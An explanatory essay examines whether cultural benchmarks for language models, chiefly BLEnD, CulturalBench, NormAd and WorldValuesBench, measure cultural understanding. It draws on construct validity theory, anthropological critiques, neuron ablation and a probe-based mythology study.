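# Do cultural benchmarks measure cultural understanding? What test design and neuron ablation show about language models

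## What would it mean for a test to measure cultural understanding?

Cultural benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Researchers use them to score large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the knowledge, norms or values of named societies. The benchmarks respond to a worry that models serve people everywhere but learn from a lopsided sample of the world's writing. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *BLEnD* that the training text is mostly English and reflects Western perspectives. Whether a high score shows that a model understands a culture depends on what the model has to do to answer correctly.

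BLEnD is a benchmark about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of its questions: "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?" The model has to choose between cookie, egg, fruit and jelly by replying with a letter. To build such items, Myung and colleagues asked people from each country the same question, usually five people per country, and counted the most common answer as correct. Most of the wrong options come from answers about other countries.

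The printed example has no answer key, but the intended answer is almost certainly fruit. In *BLEnD MCQ translated*, a reworked copy of the question set, the same question about the US offers candy, cookie, egg and fruit, and fruit is correct. Another version of the UK item has apple.

A model that picks fruit scores the point. It may know something about British nurseries, or it may have learned only that small children eat fruit almost everywhere. In the second case, it would also get the US item right without telling the two countries apart. A British reader could also argue for jelly, which is often served at children's parties. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a version of the benchmark for models that also read images, gives jelly as the answer for West Java.

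The model may also have guessed. The chance rate, the score expected from random guessing, is 25% on a four-option question. A model that knows half the answers and guesses blindly at the rest should therefore score 62.5%. Models rarely guess blindly, though. One that can rule out egg on general grounds is choosing among only three options. The chance rate also differs between tests. Yamamoto and colleagues put it at 49.85 out of 100 on WorldValuesBench, a set of survey questions that gives partial credit for near misses. A score of 50 is about what random guessing would earn on that test, but it is twice the chance rate on BLEnD.

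### Four explanations of a good score

Setting luck aside, four explanations compete, and most real scores are probably a mixture.

The generous reading of a correct answer is that the model has cultural understanding, meaning it knows what British preschoolers eat and can use that knowledge when something depends on it. The model may instead have only surface-level knowledge, which consists of stored associations between a country and a fact that it can recall without being able to apply them to a situation. Or it may be skilled with the test format and use the options to find the answer, by discarding the odd ones or favouring the kind of answer that quiz-writers tend to mark as correct.

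Scores also depend on fluency in the language of the question. English writing about preschool snacks presumably mentions fruit a lot, so a model that predicts English well is more likely to answer "fruit" even if it has learned nothing about Britain. A model might also have learned a fact but fail a question about it in Amharic because it processes Amharic poorly.

Researchers can try to separate these by changing the question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. The simplest change is to reword it. *BLEnD-Vis* includes a reversed form of the snack question, in which the model reads that jelly is the snack and has to pick the country from Greece, North Korea, Assam and West Java. A more demanding change is to remove the options, as in BLEnD's short-answer version, where a response counts as correct if it matches an answer the annotators gave.

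Changing the language takes more care because there are two ways to do it. One is to keep the UK in the question and translate everything, which tests whether the knowledge is available in the new language. The other, used in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026), is to delete the country, leaving "What is a common snack for preschool kids?", and translate the options. Each option belongs to a particular country, so the choice shows which country the model assumes when the question doesn't name one. It isn't obvious what a good model should do here. Myung and colleagues would like models to follow local norms when they reply in a local language, unless the user specifies otherwise, and on that view an answer that changes with the language may be correct.

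Finally, a test can replace quiz questions with requests for practical help. For example, a parent who has just moved to Leeds might ask a model what to pack for a three-year-old's first day at nursery. The parent isn't asking which snacks are common in the UK, and a good reply may depend on the child's allergies, the family's religion and the nursery's rules.

| If the score reflects... | Question reworded | Options removed | Country kept, language changed | Real situation |
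|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural understanding | Answer holds | Answer holds | Holds where the model reads the language well | Holds, and adapts to the circumstances |
| Surface-level knowledge | Holds in familiar wordings, may fail in reverse | Mostly holds | Holds only where the new wording still triggers the stored fact | Often fails, since little prompts the recall |
| Skill with the test format | Changes when the options change | Fails | Holds if the translated options keep their clues | Fails |
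| Language fluency | Holds within the same language | Plausible but generic answer | Follows command of the language, whatever the country | Smooth but generic advice |

These predictions are rough, and any single column is ambiguous, so only the pattern across several changes can distinguish between the explanations. A model could fail in Amharic because its Amharic is weak or because it can reach the fact only through English. Removing the options makes the questions harder to mark as well as harder to answer. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that a correct short answer can be marked wrong because its wording differs from the annotators'.

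### Construct validity

In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what it means for a test to measure a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They called such a quality a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct the test is named after. It was the main new idea of an American Psychological Association committee that spent four years on what to investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two people involved in that work, is the classic account.

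Some tests can be justified without explaining what ability they measure. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can check later whether the high scorers became good workers. For other tests, it is enough that the questions fairly sample an agreed body of material. BLEnD's users could defend it this way if they claimed only that it samples everyday facts about 16 places. A claim to measure cultural understanding is harder to defend, because there is no later outcome that everyone accepts as the true measure of such understanding and no complete list of questions to sample from.

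Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation alone needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, another person could argue that it might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students might sweat more over exams. Scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, while their correlations with social class, career aims and values are negligible. The high correlations support the anxiety interpretation, and the negligible ones matter just as much because they make it fairly safe to reject ambition.

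This rests on what they call a nomological network, a set of expected relations that ties the construct to other qualities and to things we can observe. A network for cultural understanding might include the expectation that a model with a good grasp of British daily life also judges British manners well, and that its score stays the same when the answer options are labelled with numbers instead of letters. If such expectations keep failing, we have to give up the claim about what the test measures.

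Several of the threats on their list apply to language models with little change. People have response sets, such as a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true" whatever the item says, and a model may similarly favour a particular answer letter. Coaching is also a threat. If it raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning, and the same worry applies to a model whose training contained many multiple-choice quizzes. They also give "To what extent is this test culture-free?" as a typical question of construct validity. A cultural benchmark has the opposite aim, since it is meant to measure culture and treats the influence of anything else as contamination.

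Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state how far a test reflects its construct, not to declare it valid or invalid. Builders of cultural benchmarks are borrowing this standard from psychology, which seldom meets it. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* finds that few researchers follow the recommendation and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

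People can validate a test together only if they also roughly agree on what the construct is, which is a serious constraint on tests of cultural understanding. In the 1955 paper's example, one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does.

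### Knowledge and values, or practice?

Researchers disagree about cultural understanding in much the same way. Yamamoto and colleagues define it as knowledge specific to a culture and the ability to capture differences in values between cultural backgrounds. This definition suits measurement because quiz questions can cover the knowledge and survey questions can cover the values, with etiquette somewhere between the two. Knowledge, values and etiquette are each a cultural attribute, meaning an aspect of culture that a benchmark covers.

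Anthropologists tend to find this static. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, trace the objection through three figures. Franz Boas argued against describing a culture as a list of traits and wanted each culture understood through its own history. Clifford Geertz described culture as webs of significance that people weave themselves, so studying it means interpreting what actions mean to the people involved. Erving Goffman saw people as performing and negotiating social meaning when they interact. On this view, culture is something people do, and a model would show understanding by responding well as a situation unfolds.

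AlKhamissi and colleagues draw on this background to distinguish four ways benchmarks frame culture: as knowledge, as preference, as dynamics (culture enacted in context) and as bias. The two-part definition covers knowledge and preference but not enactment. AlKhamissi and colleagues place BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics, but the dynamics label seems generous. The snack item has no speaker, audience or occasion, and it is hard to see what a model could enact by choosing a letter.

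*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) goes further and criticises the "trivia-centered paradigm". A fixed reference answer assumes one correct response, so it penalises legitimate variation within a culture. Much cultural competence also lies in tasks that nobody labels as cultural. In Korean professional life, for example, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, and a model could know every fact in a quiz about Korea and still write the email badly. The paper also treats language as part of culture, which makes it hard to separate cultural knowledge from fluency, since choosing the right level of politeness in Korean requires both.

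If the right response always depends on who is speaking to whom, as the practice view holds, it is difficult to say in advance what would count as failure, and a claim that nothing can contradict is no use for validation. The narrower definition at least makes claims that can be proved wrong. The two sides do share some ground, because practice needs facts. The parent in Leeds gets poor advice from a model that doesn't know what British nurseries serve, and Oh and colleagues accept that such knowledge matters. The two sides disagree about whether it is enough, and here the anthropologists have the better case, because we wouldn't ordinarily say that someone understands a culture if they can recite its customs but never notice when one applies.

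### Layers, neurons and ablation

Cronbach and Meehl also recommended studying the process behind an answer. If students fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, their low scores aren't evidence that they are weak at mathematics. With a language model, researchers can alter this process as well as observe it.

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model updates each token's vector by adding two terms to it:

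new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention module moves information between tokens. In the snack question, it can carry "UK" and "preschool" to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information already at each token, handling each token separately. Researchers often link it to stored facts. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and those probabilities determine which letter it gives.

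A neuron is one number inside a layer, which the model computes from the input and passes on to later layers. The resemblance to a brain cell is loose. A model typically has millions of neurons, and their role is easiest to see in the MLP, whose output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + n_Nv_N

Training fixes the vectors v, while the weights n depend on the input text. Yamamoto and colleagues follow an earlier proposal that this works like a memory: each n measures how well the text matches some pattern, and the model then adds the corresponding v. A neuron might, for example, take a large value for text about British food and push the model towards certain answers, though real neurons are seldom that simple. In recent models, each n is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. Yamamoto and colleagues treat the gate as the neuron because a gate of zero removes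 the whole term.

Ablation, or masking, means setting chosen neurons to zero while the model runs, to see what it can no longer do. Nothing else in the model changes. For a single neuron and a single question, the effect is a subtraction:

effect = P(correct answer, neuron as normal) − P(correct answer, neuron at zero)

If the probability of "fruit" falls from 0.70 to 0.40, for example, that neuron was contributing 0.30. Ablating millions of neurons one at a time would take enormous computing power, so researchers estimate each neuron's contribution with an attribution score and then ablate the neurons with high scores together.

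Cronbach and Meehl cite Porteus, who found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test but showed no impairment on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planfulness. His argument depended on both results, because if the patients had got worse at everything, the maze scores would have shown only that the operations did harm. Ablation studies of language models include control benchmarks for the same reason. These test some other ability that the ablation should leave intact.

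Each explanation of a good score predicts a different result if researchers find neurons that help a model answer questions like the one about snacks and switch them off. If those neurons mainly support skill with multiple choice, scores should also fall on multiple-choice tests unrelated to culture. If they support command of English, performance on most English tasks should suffer. If they store only associations between countries and facts, quiz scores should drop while judgements of manners and values stay largely intact. If they support a broader cultural understanding, scores on knowledge, etiquette and values should all fall, while scores on the control benchmarks stay about the same.

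## Which parts of culture do the main benchmarks cover?

Researchers need separate tests of knowledge, etiquette and values to see whether scores on the three fall together. Yamamoto and colleagues used four benchmarks. BLEnD and CulturalBench have questions about everyday facts and customs, NormAd has short stories about manners, and WorldValuesBench has questions from an international opinion survey. If all four tested much the same thing, a fall on all of them would be little evidence that knowledge, etiquette and values fall together, so it matters where the items came from and how answers are scored.

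### Everyday life: BLEnD

Myung and colleagues built BLEnD from 500 question templates. At least two native annotators per country wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. The researchers then deleted duplicates and any question that made sense in only one place. This lets them ask the same questions everywhere, but it excludes anything peculiar to one society, such as Bonfire Night.

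Native speakers who had spent more than half their lives in the country supplied the answers, although the researchers couldn't find enough such people for North Korea. Each person could give up to three answers. All five Americans named basketball as the most popular indoor sport in the US. For the UK, swimming and netball got two votes each, and three of the Ethiopians said they didn't know. Across the benchmark, an average of 3.16 people out of five gave the most popular answer. One or two people from each country then reviewed the answers, removed those based on misunderstandings and merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep".

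When people give different answers, such as swimming and netball, the short-answer version accepts both, but the multiple-choice version accepts only the most popular one. A random guess has practically no chance of being right in the short-answer version.

The 2024 paper reports 15,000 short-answer questions and 37,557 multiple-choice ones, while the multiple-choice set that Yamamoto and colleagues downloaded has 306,000. With 500 templates and 16 places, there are at most 8,000 combinations of question and place, so the rest of the multiple-choice items repeat these combinations and differ only in their options. This repetition also changes the balance of topics. Food accounts for 21% of the templates but a third of the 37,557 items, while family drops from 13% to 2%, with only 20 family items for West Java. Food, holidays and sport make up 83% of the set, so an unweighted average mostly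 reflects performance on those three topics. Yamamoto and colleagues reduced the problem by using at most five items per question.

In 2024, the 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79.2% on short-answer questions about the US in English and 12.2% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Recent multiple-choice scores are far higher. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) reports the results of a competition built on BLEnD, in which the best entry scored 98.5% overall on the original multiple-choice set. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 97% for the UK and 77% for Ethiopia. According to *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), a report by one of the competing teams, the organisers withheld BLEnD from training to test whether systems could generalise. But the questions and answers have been online since 2024, so some of the underlying models may have been trained on them.

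### Local customs: CulturalBench

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *CulturalBench* to capture the peculiarities that BLEnD's method filters out. Annotators recalled a custom from their own lives, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned the custom into a question with four options, such as "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?", with a book among the wrong answers. The annotator could then try the question on another AI model and revise it to make it harder, for example by negating it. The test's difficulty therefore partly reflects what the models of 2024 got wrong.

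Coverage depends on which topics people thought of. Food accounts for 39% of the questions from Italy, and religion for 24% of those from Israel. Chiu and colleagues count this as a strength because nobody fixed the topics in advance. They sorted the questions into 17 topics afterwards. But the uneven coverage makes comparisons between countries less reliable than in BLEnD, because a model's scores for Italy and Israel come from rather different tests.

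CulturalBench's questions were checked more strictly than BLEnD's, whose finished multiple-choice questions nobody reviewed. Five people from each country or region answered every CulturalBench question about it. All were nationals who had lived there before the age of 18. They could select several options or say that they didn't know, and a question stayed only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. This cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696, or about 38 for each of 45 countries and regions. Of these, 142 have more than one correct answer. Even after this check, a question about how Indonesians get around lists the overlapping options "motorcycles" and "scooters" separately.

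The figures above and the scores below are for the version with 1,696 questions, but Yamamoto and colleagues used a version with about 1,230.

CulturalBench has two scoring rules. In the Easy version, the model picks one of four options, as in BLEnD. In the Hard version, it judges each option separately as true or false and scores only if all four judgements are right, so random guessing succeeds 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time. Among models released up to early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard. People scored 92.4%. Yamamoto and colleagues used the Easy version.

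### Etiquette: NormAd

A model might know that a custom exists without recognising a breach of it, so *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models with stories. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the model has to judge whether this was acceptable. If the story is set in Egypt, the correct answer is no, because guests there should leave a little food to signal abundance.

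That rule comes from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that draws on interviews with members of many communities. GPT-4 wrote the stories from the site's etiquette pages. For each country and topic, Rao and colleagues requested three stories in which someone follows a norm, three in which someone breaks one, and three neutral stories. The stories omit their location. The tested model receives context separately, at one of three levels of detail: the country alone, the country with an abstract value such as appreciation of the host's effort, or the rule itself. When the model is given the rule, the task is close to reading comprehension. Yamamoto and colleagues gave only the country, so the model had to supply the rule itself.

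GPT-4 also did most of the checking. It compared the stories with the rules in three rounds, and the researchers regenerated the ones that didn't match. After further checks, 2,633 stories from 75 countries remained. People reviewed only samples of the data. Crowd workers from the US, Mexico and India reviewed 300 items and on average endorsed 84.2% of what they checked. Two graduate students with the rules in front of them labelled another 480 and matched the official answers 95.6% of the time. In the one test that relied on local knowledge, students from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories each about their own country and scored 91.6%. Rao and colleagues report no check by local people for the other 70 or so countries, where the Atlas is the only source of local knowledge.

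The score is the percentage of stories that the model labels correctly, and random guessing among the three labels would score 33.3%. In 2024, the best models scored 51–56% when given only the country. GPT-4 scored 87.6% when given the rule, though it may have had an advantage on stories that it wrote. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of what the benchmark measures, criticizes the neutral label.

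### Values: WorldValuesBench

*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts its questions from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers questioned 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022. It uses 239 questions with answers on an ordered scale. A typical one is "how important is leisure time in your life?", which people answer from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The model receives some facts about a person's background and has to predict that person's answer. The reference is whatever the person told the interviewer, so there is no answer key to check.

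This produces about 21.5 million items, so Zhao and colleagues also made a smaller probe set of 8,280. It has 36 questions and five respondents from each of 46 groups, defined by continent, education level and whether people live in a town or the countryside. Researchers still use it, for example in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026).

A model can't be expected to guess every individual's opinion, so Zhao and colleagues compare the spread of its answers with the spread of human answers. They rescale all answers to run from 0 to 1 and compute the Wasserstein distance:

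W = ∫₀¹ |U(x) − V(x)| dx

Here U(x) is the share of human answers at or below x, and V(x) is the same share for the model. W is the average distance the model's answers would have to move to match the human ones. Suppose half the people answer 1 on the leisure question and half answer 2, while the model always answers 2. Half of the model's answers would have to move a third of the scale, so W is about 0.17.

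Zhao and colleagues then report how often a model stays below a threshold such as 0.2. The model in this example would pass, even though it missed the disagreement completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best of the four models they tested in 2024, came within 0.2 on 75% of the questions but within 0.1 on only a third. There is no single chance rate, so they use a baseline that spreads its answers evenly over the scale. Two of the four models did worse than this baseline.

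Yamamoto and colleagues use a simpler rule. They tell the model only the country, take the most common answer there as correct, and give partial credit:

score = 100 × (1 − |a − p| / d)

In this formula, a is the most common answer, p is the model's prediction, and d is the largest possible distance from a on that scale. If a is 1 on a four-point scale, the predictions 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 100, 67, 33 and 0. A random guess averages 50 on this question, which explains why the chance rate for the whole test is close to 50. The rule is easy to apply, but it discards most of the survey data. It treats a country where 51% of people call leisure very important the same as one where 95% do.

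| Benchmark | Cultural attribute | Format | Language | Unit of culture | Items | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Everyday knowledge | Short answer, or one of four options | 13 languages for short answers, English for multiple choice | 16 countries and regions | 15,000 short-answer, 37,557 multiple-choice | About 0, or 25% |
| CulturalBench | Customs and everyday knowledge | One of four options (Easy), or four true/false judgements (Hard) | English | 45 countries and regions | 1,696 | 25%, or 6.25% |
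| NormAd | Etiquette | Story with one of three labels | English | 75 countries | 2,633 | 33.3% |
| WorldValuesBench | Values | Rating on a scale | English | Demographic groups; whole countries in the ablation study | 21.5 million, with 8,280 in the probe set | No single rate; 49.85 with country scoring |

The variety of sources is an advantage for an ablation study. BLEnD and CulturalBench rely on annotators' own experience, NormAd on a website and GPT-4, and WorldValuesBench on survey interviews, so the quirks of one dataset are unlikely to explain a drop in scores on all four benchmarks. The formats vary less than the sources, since every item in the study by Yamamoto and colleagues, except BLEnD's short-answer questions, has the model reply in English with a single letter or digit.

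### What the four leave out

AlKhamissi and colleagues published a review of 20 cultural benchmarks in October 2025, including BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd. They use four framings: knowledge, preference, bias and dynamics (called "performance" in their abstract). They assign CulturalBench to knowledge and NormAd to preference. The review doesn't include WorldValuesBench, but a survey-based test like it would also belong under preference. They find that most of the prominent benchmarks stay within knowledge and preference.

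None of the four benchmarks tests for bias, so a model could do well on them and still rely on stereotypes. When Myung and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong answers, they found that it often answered food questions about West Java with seblak, one of the region's best-known dishes, regardless of the question. In BLEnD, such an answer is scored as an ordinary mistake, or as correct if seblak happens to be the right answer.

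The review also lists six faults in how researchers build benchmarks, one of which is treating countries as stand-ins for cultures. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite the anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson, who argue that nation-states are products of politics, colonisation and migration, so people within a country's borders don't all share one way of life. The review identifies this fault in BLEnD and five other benchmarks, but not in CulturalBench or NormAd. Both of those also file every item under a country or region, so the practice is more common than the review's table suggests.

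Some questions about Welsh customs initially failed CulturalBench's check because annotators from elsewhere in the UK didn't know the answers. Chiu and colleagues recovered these questions by recruiting people who lived in Wales, but they could do this only for the UK and the US, because the recruitment platform offered no finer grouping for most other places. Questions about regional customs in India or Nigeria may well have dropped out for the same reason. BLEnD does better in some cases, with separate sets for West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria, but these places are also large, and the five annotators for a question sometimes came from the same locality.

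WorldValuesBench is the exception because its data show how answers vary with age, religion, income and education within a country. Zhao and colleagues built their scoring around such demographic groups. The ablation study scores answers at the country level, so it doesn't measure this variation.

The benchmarks cover disputed norms even less. CulturalBench's four-out-of-five rule removes questions on which people disagree much. The multiple-choice version of BLEnD keeps some of these questions but accepts only the most popular answer. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas gives only the dominant account of each country. AlKhamissi and colleagues want datasets to record disagreement as evidence about a culture. This would be fairly easy with BLEnD, because its files already include the number of votes for each answer. A researcher could give a model credit for answering that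 Britons are split between swimming and netball.

All four benchmarks also capture culture at only one period in time. Some of the survey answers in WorldValuesBench date from 2017, before the pandemic, and Zhao and colleagues warn users that values change. A model that has learned a more recent shift in opinion would lose points for it.

None of the tests involves a conversation either. NormAd comes closest because it describes a social situation, but the model judges the story without taking part in it. A guest in Cairo who wasn't sure what to do with the last of the food could watch the other guests or ask a friend, but a model taking these tests can't ask anything and never has to repair a mistake.

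### The case for countries and fixed answers

The designers know about most of these problems and have reasons for their choices, one of which is comparability. Because people in 16 places answered the same BLEnD questions, Myung and colleagues could measure how much their answers overlap. The overlap is greatest between Indonesia and West Java, the US and the UK, and Spain and Mexico. It is smallest between Northern Nigeria and each of Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea. This is roughly what one would expect if the country and region labels carry real information about how people live. Grouping questions by country can also expose differences that grouping by language would miss. GPT-4 scored 31.6 percentage points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, although the questions about both were in Korean.

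With fixed answers, researchers can mark tens of thousands of replies automatically. Myung and colleagues added the multiple-choice version partly because models kept writing long sentences where the annotators had used one or two words. The strict voting rule in CulturalBench has a similar justification. It is reasonable to mark a model's answer wrong if it contradicts four out of five local people, but much less clearly so if the vote is three to two.

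Chiu and colleagues defend asking every question in English by arguing that a model may know a lot about Bangladesh but read Bengali badly. Using English keeps weak Bengali from lowering the score. Among the critics, AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that surveys allow comparisons across many populations and models, and they would keep the nation as one layer of analysis among several.

These arguments support a modest claim, such as that a model knows fewer widely shared facts about Ethiopia than about the UK. But most people who use the scores want to make a larger claim about cultural understanding. The gaps in coverage matter for that claim, because a test can have only fair items and still leave out most of what people in a country argue about.

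### Can a theory decide what to cover?

In *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier benchmark designers chose their topics by intuition. They base their own scheme on the iceberg theory of culture, which holds that visible customs rest on a larger set of hidden assumptions. Its 140 dimensions fall into three layers: institutional norms, which include geography and festivals; behavioural patterns; and core values and social structures. By their count, BLEnD has six dimensions and WorldValuesBench has 12.

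The comparison favors CultureScope because it sets the finest subdivisions of that scheme against the broad topics of the others. At coarser levels, CultureScope has 18 topics or five categories, which is much closer to the other benchmarks. A scheme like this still makes gaps easier to see. A designer who has to fill a category for social structure will notice if it is empty, and BLEnD's topics include no such category.

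Zhang and colleagues turn each dimension into a web search, such as one for festivals in Spanish culture. GPT-4o extracts statements from the pages, and a language model writes questions from the statements. Some questions ask for a fact, and some ask for the meaning behind a custom. Others contain a misleading assumption that the tested model should catch, or require it to combine several pieces of knowledge. Each culture has about 11,000 questions in English and about 11,000 in the local language. Reviewers approved at least 97% of the statements and at least 99% of the questions they sampled. In 2025, GPT-4o correctly answered 87.5% of the English questions about Spanish-speaking culture and 78.0% of those about Chinese culture.

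Although the headings come from the theory, the content comes from the web, where everyday habits, such as what children eat at school, seldom appear. Myung and colleagues recruited people for BLEnD because of this gap. A web search for such a habit will tend to find what someone thought worth explaining to outsiders.

Zhang and colleagues have so far covered only two cultures with CultureScope, and one is the whole Spanish-speaking world. BLEnD at least separates Spain from Mexico. Zhang and colleagues also list the Cultural Atlas among their sources. Doing well on both CultureScope and NormAd would therefore be weaker evidence of a model's broad knowledge than it looks, because some of the questions in both may come from the same pages.

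## Does choosing the right option show that a model has the knowledge?

In most of these benchmarks, the prompt includes the right answer. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list of four cities, and language models can also pick out more right answers than they can produce. This matters because people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely give it options to choose from.

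BLEnD covers the same topics in short-answer and multiple-choice questions. Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, scored 83% on short-answer questions about the US and 93% on multiple-choice ones. The scores were 56% and 88% for West Java, and 38% and 76% for Northern Nigeria. All these scores are for questions in English.

Blind guessing accounts for only part of this gap. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + 0.25(1 − k). A score of 76.4% gives k = (0.764 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 69%. That is still 31 points above GPT-4's short-answer score for Northern Nigeria.

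But the question sets also differ. Myung and colleagues left a question out of the multiple-choice set if it didn't apply in even one country, if too many annotators didn't know the answer, or if no two annotators agreed on one. They attribute the higher scores to the better-defined questions that remained. Some of the wrong options are also easy to rule out, because when there weren't enough real answers from other countries, the researchers told GPT-4 to invent options that wouldn't be an answer in any country.

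Across countries, average scores in the two English formats correlate at 0.98. Multiple choice is therefore a good guide to which countries models know least about, but not to how much they know, because the correlation would be the same if every multiple-choice score were 30 points higher.

### Ten sun gods

A cleaner comparison needs the same facts in both formats. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) uses facts from mythology to make one. It takes 27 roles, such as sun god and divine smith, from a standard catalogue of motifs in folk literature. For each role, it lists one figure from each of ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. For example, the sun god is Ra in Egypt, Amaterasu in Japan and Päivä in Finland. Four of the 270 combinations of role and tradition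 have no matching figure, which leaves 266.

The researchers ran three tests on 18 open models, the largest with 34 billion parameters. In the naming test, the model had to answer a question such as "Who is the Finnish sun god?" with only the name. The researchers asked each question in five English wordings and gave credit if at least three replies contained the expected name. In the selection test, the model chose from a list of the figures who fill that role in the ten traditions, so random guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

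The third test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers. Here the model read a sentence saying that Päivä embodies the role of the sun god, with no mention of Finland. The researchers averaged the numbers for the name's tokens at one layer into a vector h. The probe then computed a score for each culture c,

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

and picked the culture with the highest score. Training sets the weights w and b. The researchers trained the probe on four fifths of the names, tested it on the rest, and reported the layer where it did best.

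| Model | Probe identifies the culture | Model selects the name | Model produces the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mean of 18 models | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Larger models within a family were better at producing names, but the gap between probe and naming didn't close in any family.

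The matched options are the best part of the design. If the options for the Finnish sun god were Päivä, a river, a sword and a festival, a model could answer correctly by picking the only god. When every option is a sun god, matching the topic doesn't help, and the model has to connect a name with a tradition.

But the same design makes the role irrelevant, because a model can answer correctly by recognizing which name is Finnish, even with no knowledge of who Päivä is. Spelling is often enough to identify the tradition. Chelombitko and colleagues trained a classifier only on short runs of letters from the names, and it identified the right tradition 60% of the time, not far below the models' mean selection score of 67%. Producing the name requires knowledge of both the tradition and the role, so some of the fall from 67% to 26% comes from a harder question and not just from the missing options.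 Adding other Finnish figures to the list, such as the thunder god Ukko and the smith Ilmarinen, would make selection depend on the role as well.

### What a probe can't show

Chelombitko and colleagues interpret the results as a failure of output, in which the models represent the cultural distinctions internally but default to better-known traditions when answering. The probe is weak support for this because it starts from the name, and many people could recognize a name as Finnish without being able to recall it. The probe shows that when a model reads "Päivä", its internal numbers carry the information that the name is Finnish, but not that "Päivä" is available inside the model when someone asks for the Finnish sun god.

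The researchers acknowledge that a probe can also find information that the model never uses. The probe's accuracy also doesn't set an upper limit on what a model knows, since five of the 18 models selected the right name more often than the probe identified the right culture, Gemma-4-31B by 26 points. For one small Gemma model, the probe did not outperform the spelling classifier by a statistically reliable margin.

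The researchers ran two further experiments to find where the answer forms. In the first, they converted the numbers at each layer into word predictions and found that the expected names began to rank first only in the last 12% of layers. In the second, they swapped internal numbers between prompts about different cultures. The swaps changed which culture's name the model preferred, with the largest effect in the last quarter of the layers. But these layers are just before the output, so a swap there would carry over whatever answer was forming. The experiments help locate the answer, but they can't show whether the model had the right name and lost it or never found it.

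The wrong answers look more like ignorance. If "Zeus" were crowding out "Ukko", the same wrong name should keep coming up. But when all five replies to a question were wrong, their first words agreed only 1.1% of the time. Wrong replies tended to be refusals, hedges or other figures from the right tradition. A model that knows some Finnish mythology but not this name would answer in much the same way.

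The selection test provides better evidence of a bias towards Greek answers, since 49% of the wrong answers to Roman questions were the Greek figure for the same role. Even this may partly reflect the answer key, which gives Greece and Rome the same sun god, flood survivor and fire thief.

### Are open answers marked too harshly?

A defender of multiple choice could reply that the models know more than the naming test measures. The answer key generally has one main name per question. For the Greek sun god it lists Apollo, so a model that answers Helios, who drives the sun across the sky, gets no credit. Most traditions also have several figures who would fit the roles involving transformations, giants or demons. The selection test avoids this problem because its list contains only one figure from each tradition.

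Some entries have more serious faults than missing answers. The published list describes one role as the thunder god's weapon, but the Greek answer is Zeus, while the Indian answer is the vajra, which is a weapon. If the models saw that description, the correct Greek answer, "thunderbolt", would have been marked wrong. The entry for an Egyptian fire thief is "Prometheus-equivalent", which isn't a name. Chelombitko and colleagues removed three descriptive phrases from the selection test but kept them in the naming test.

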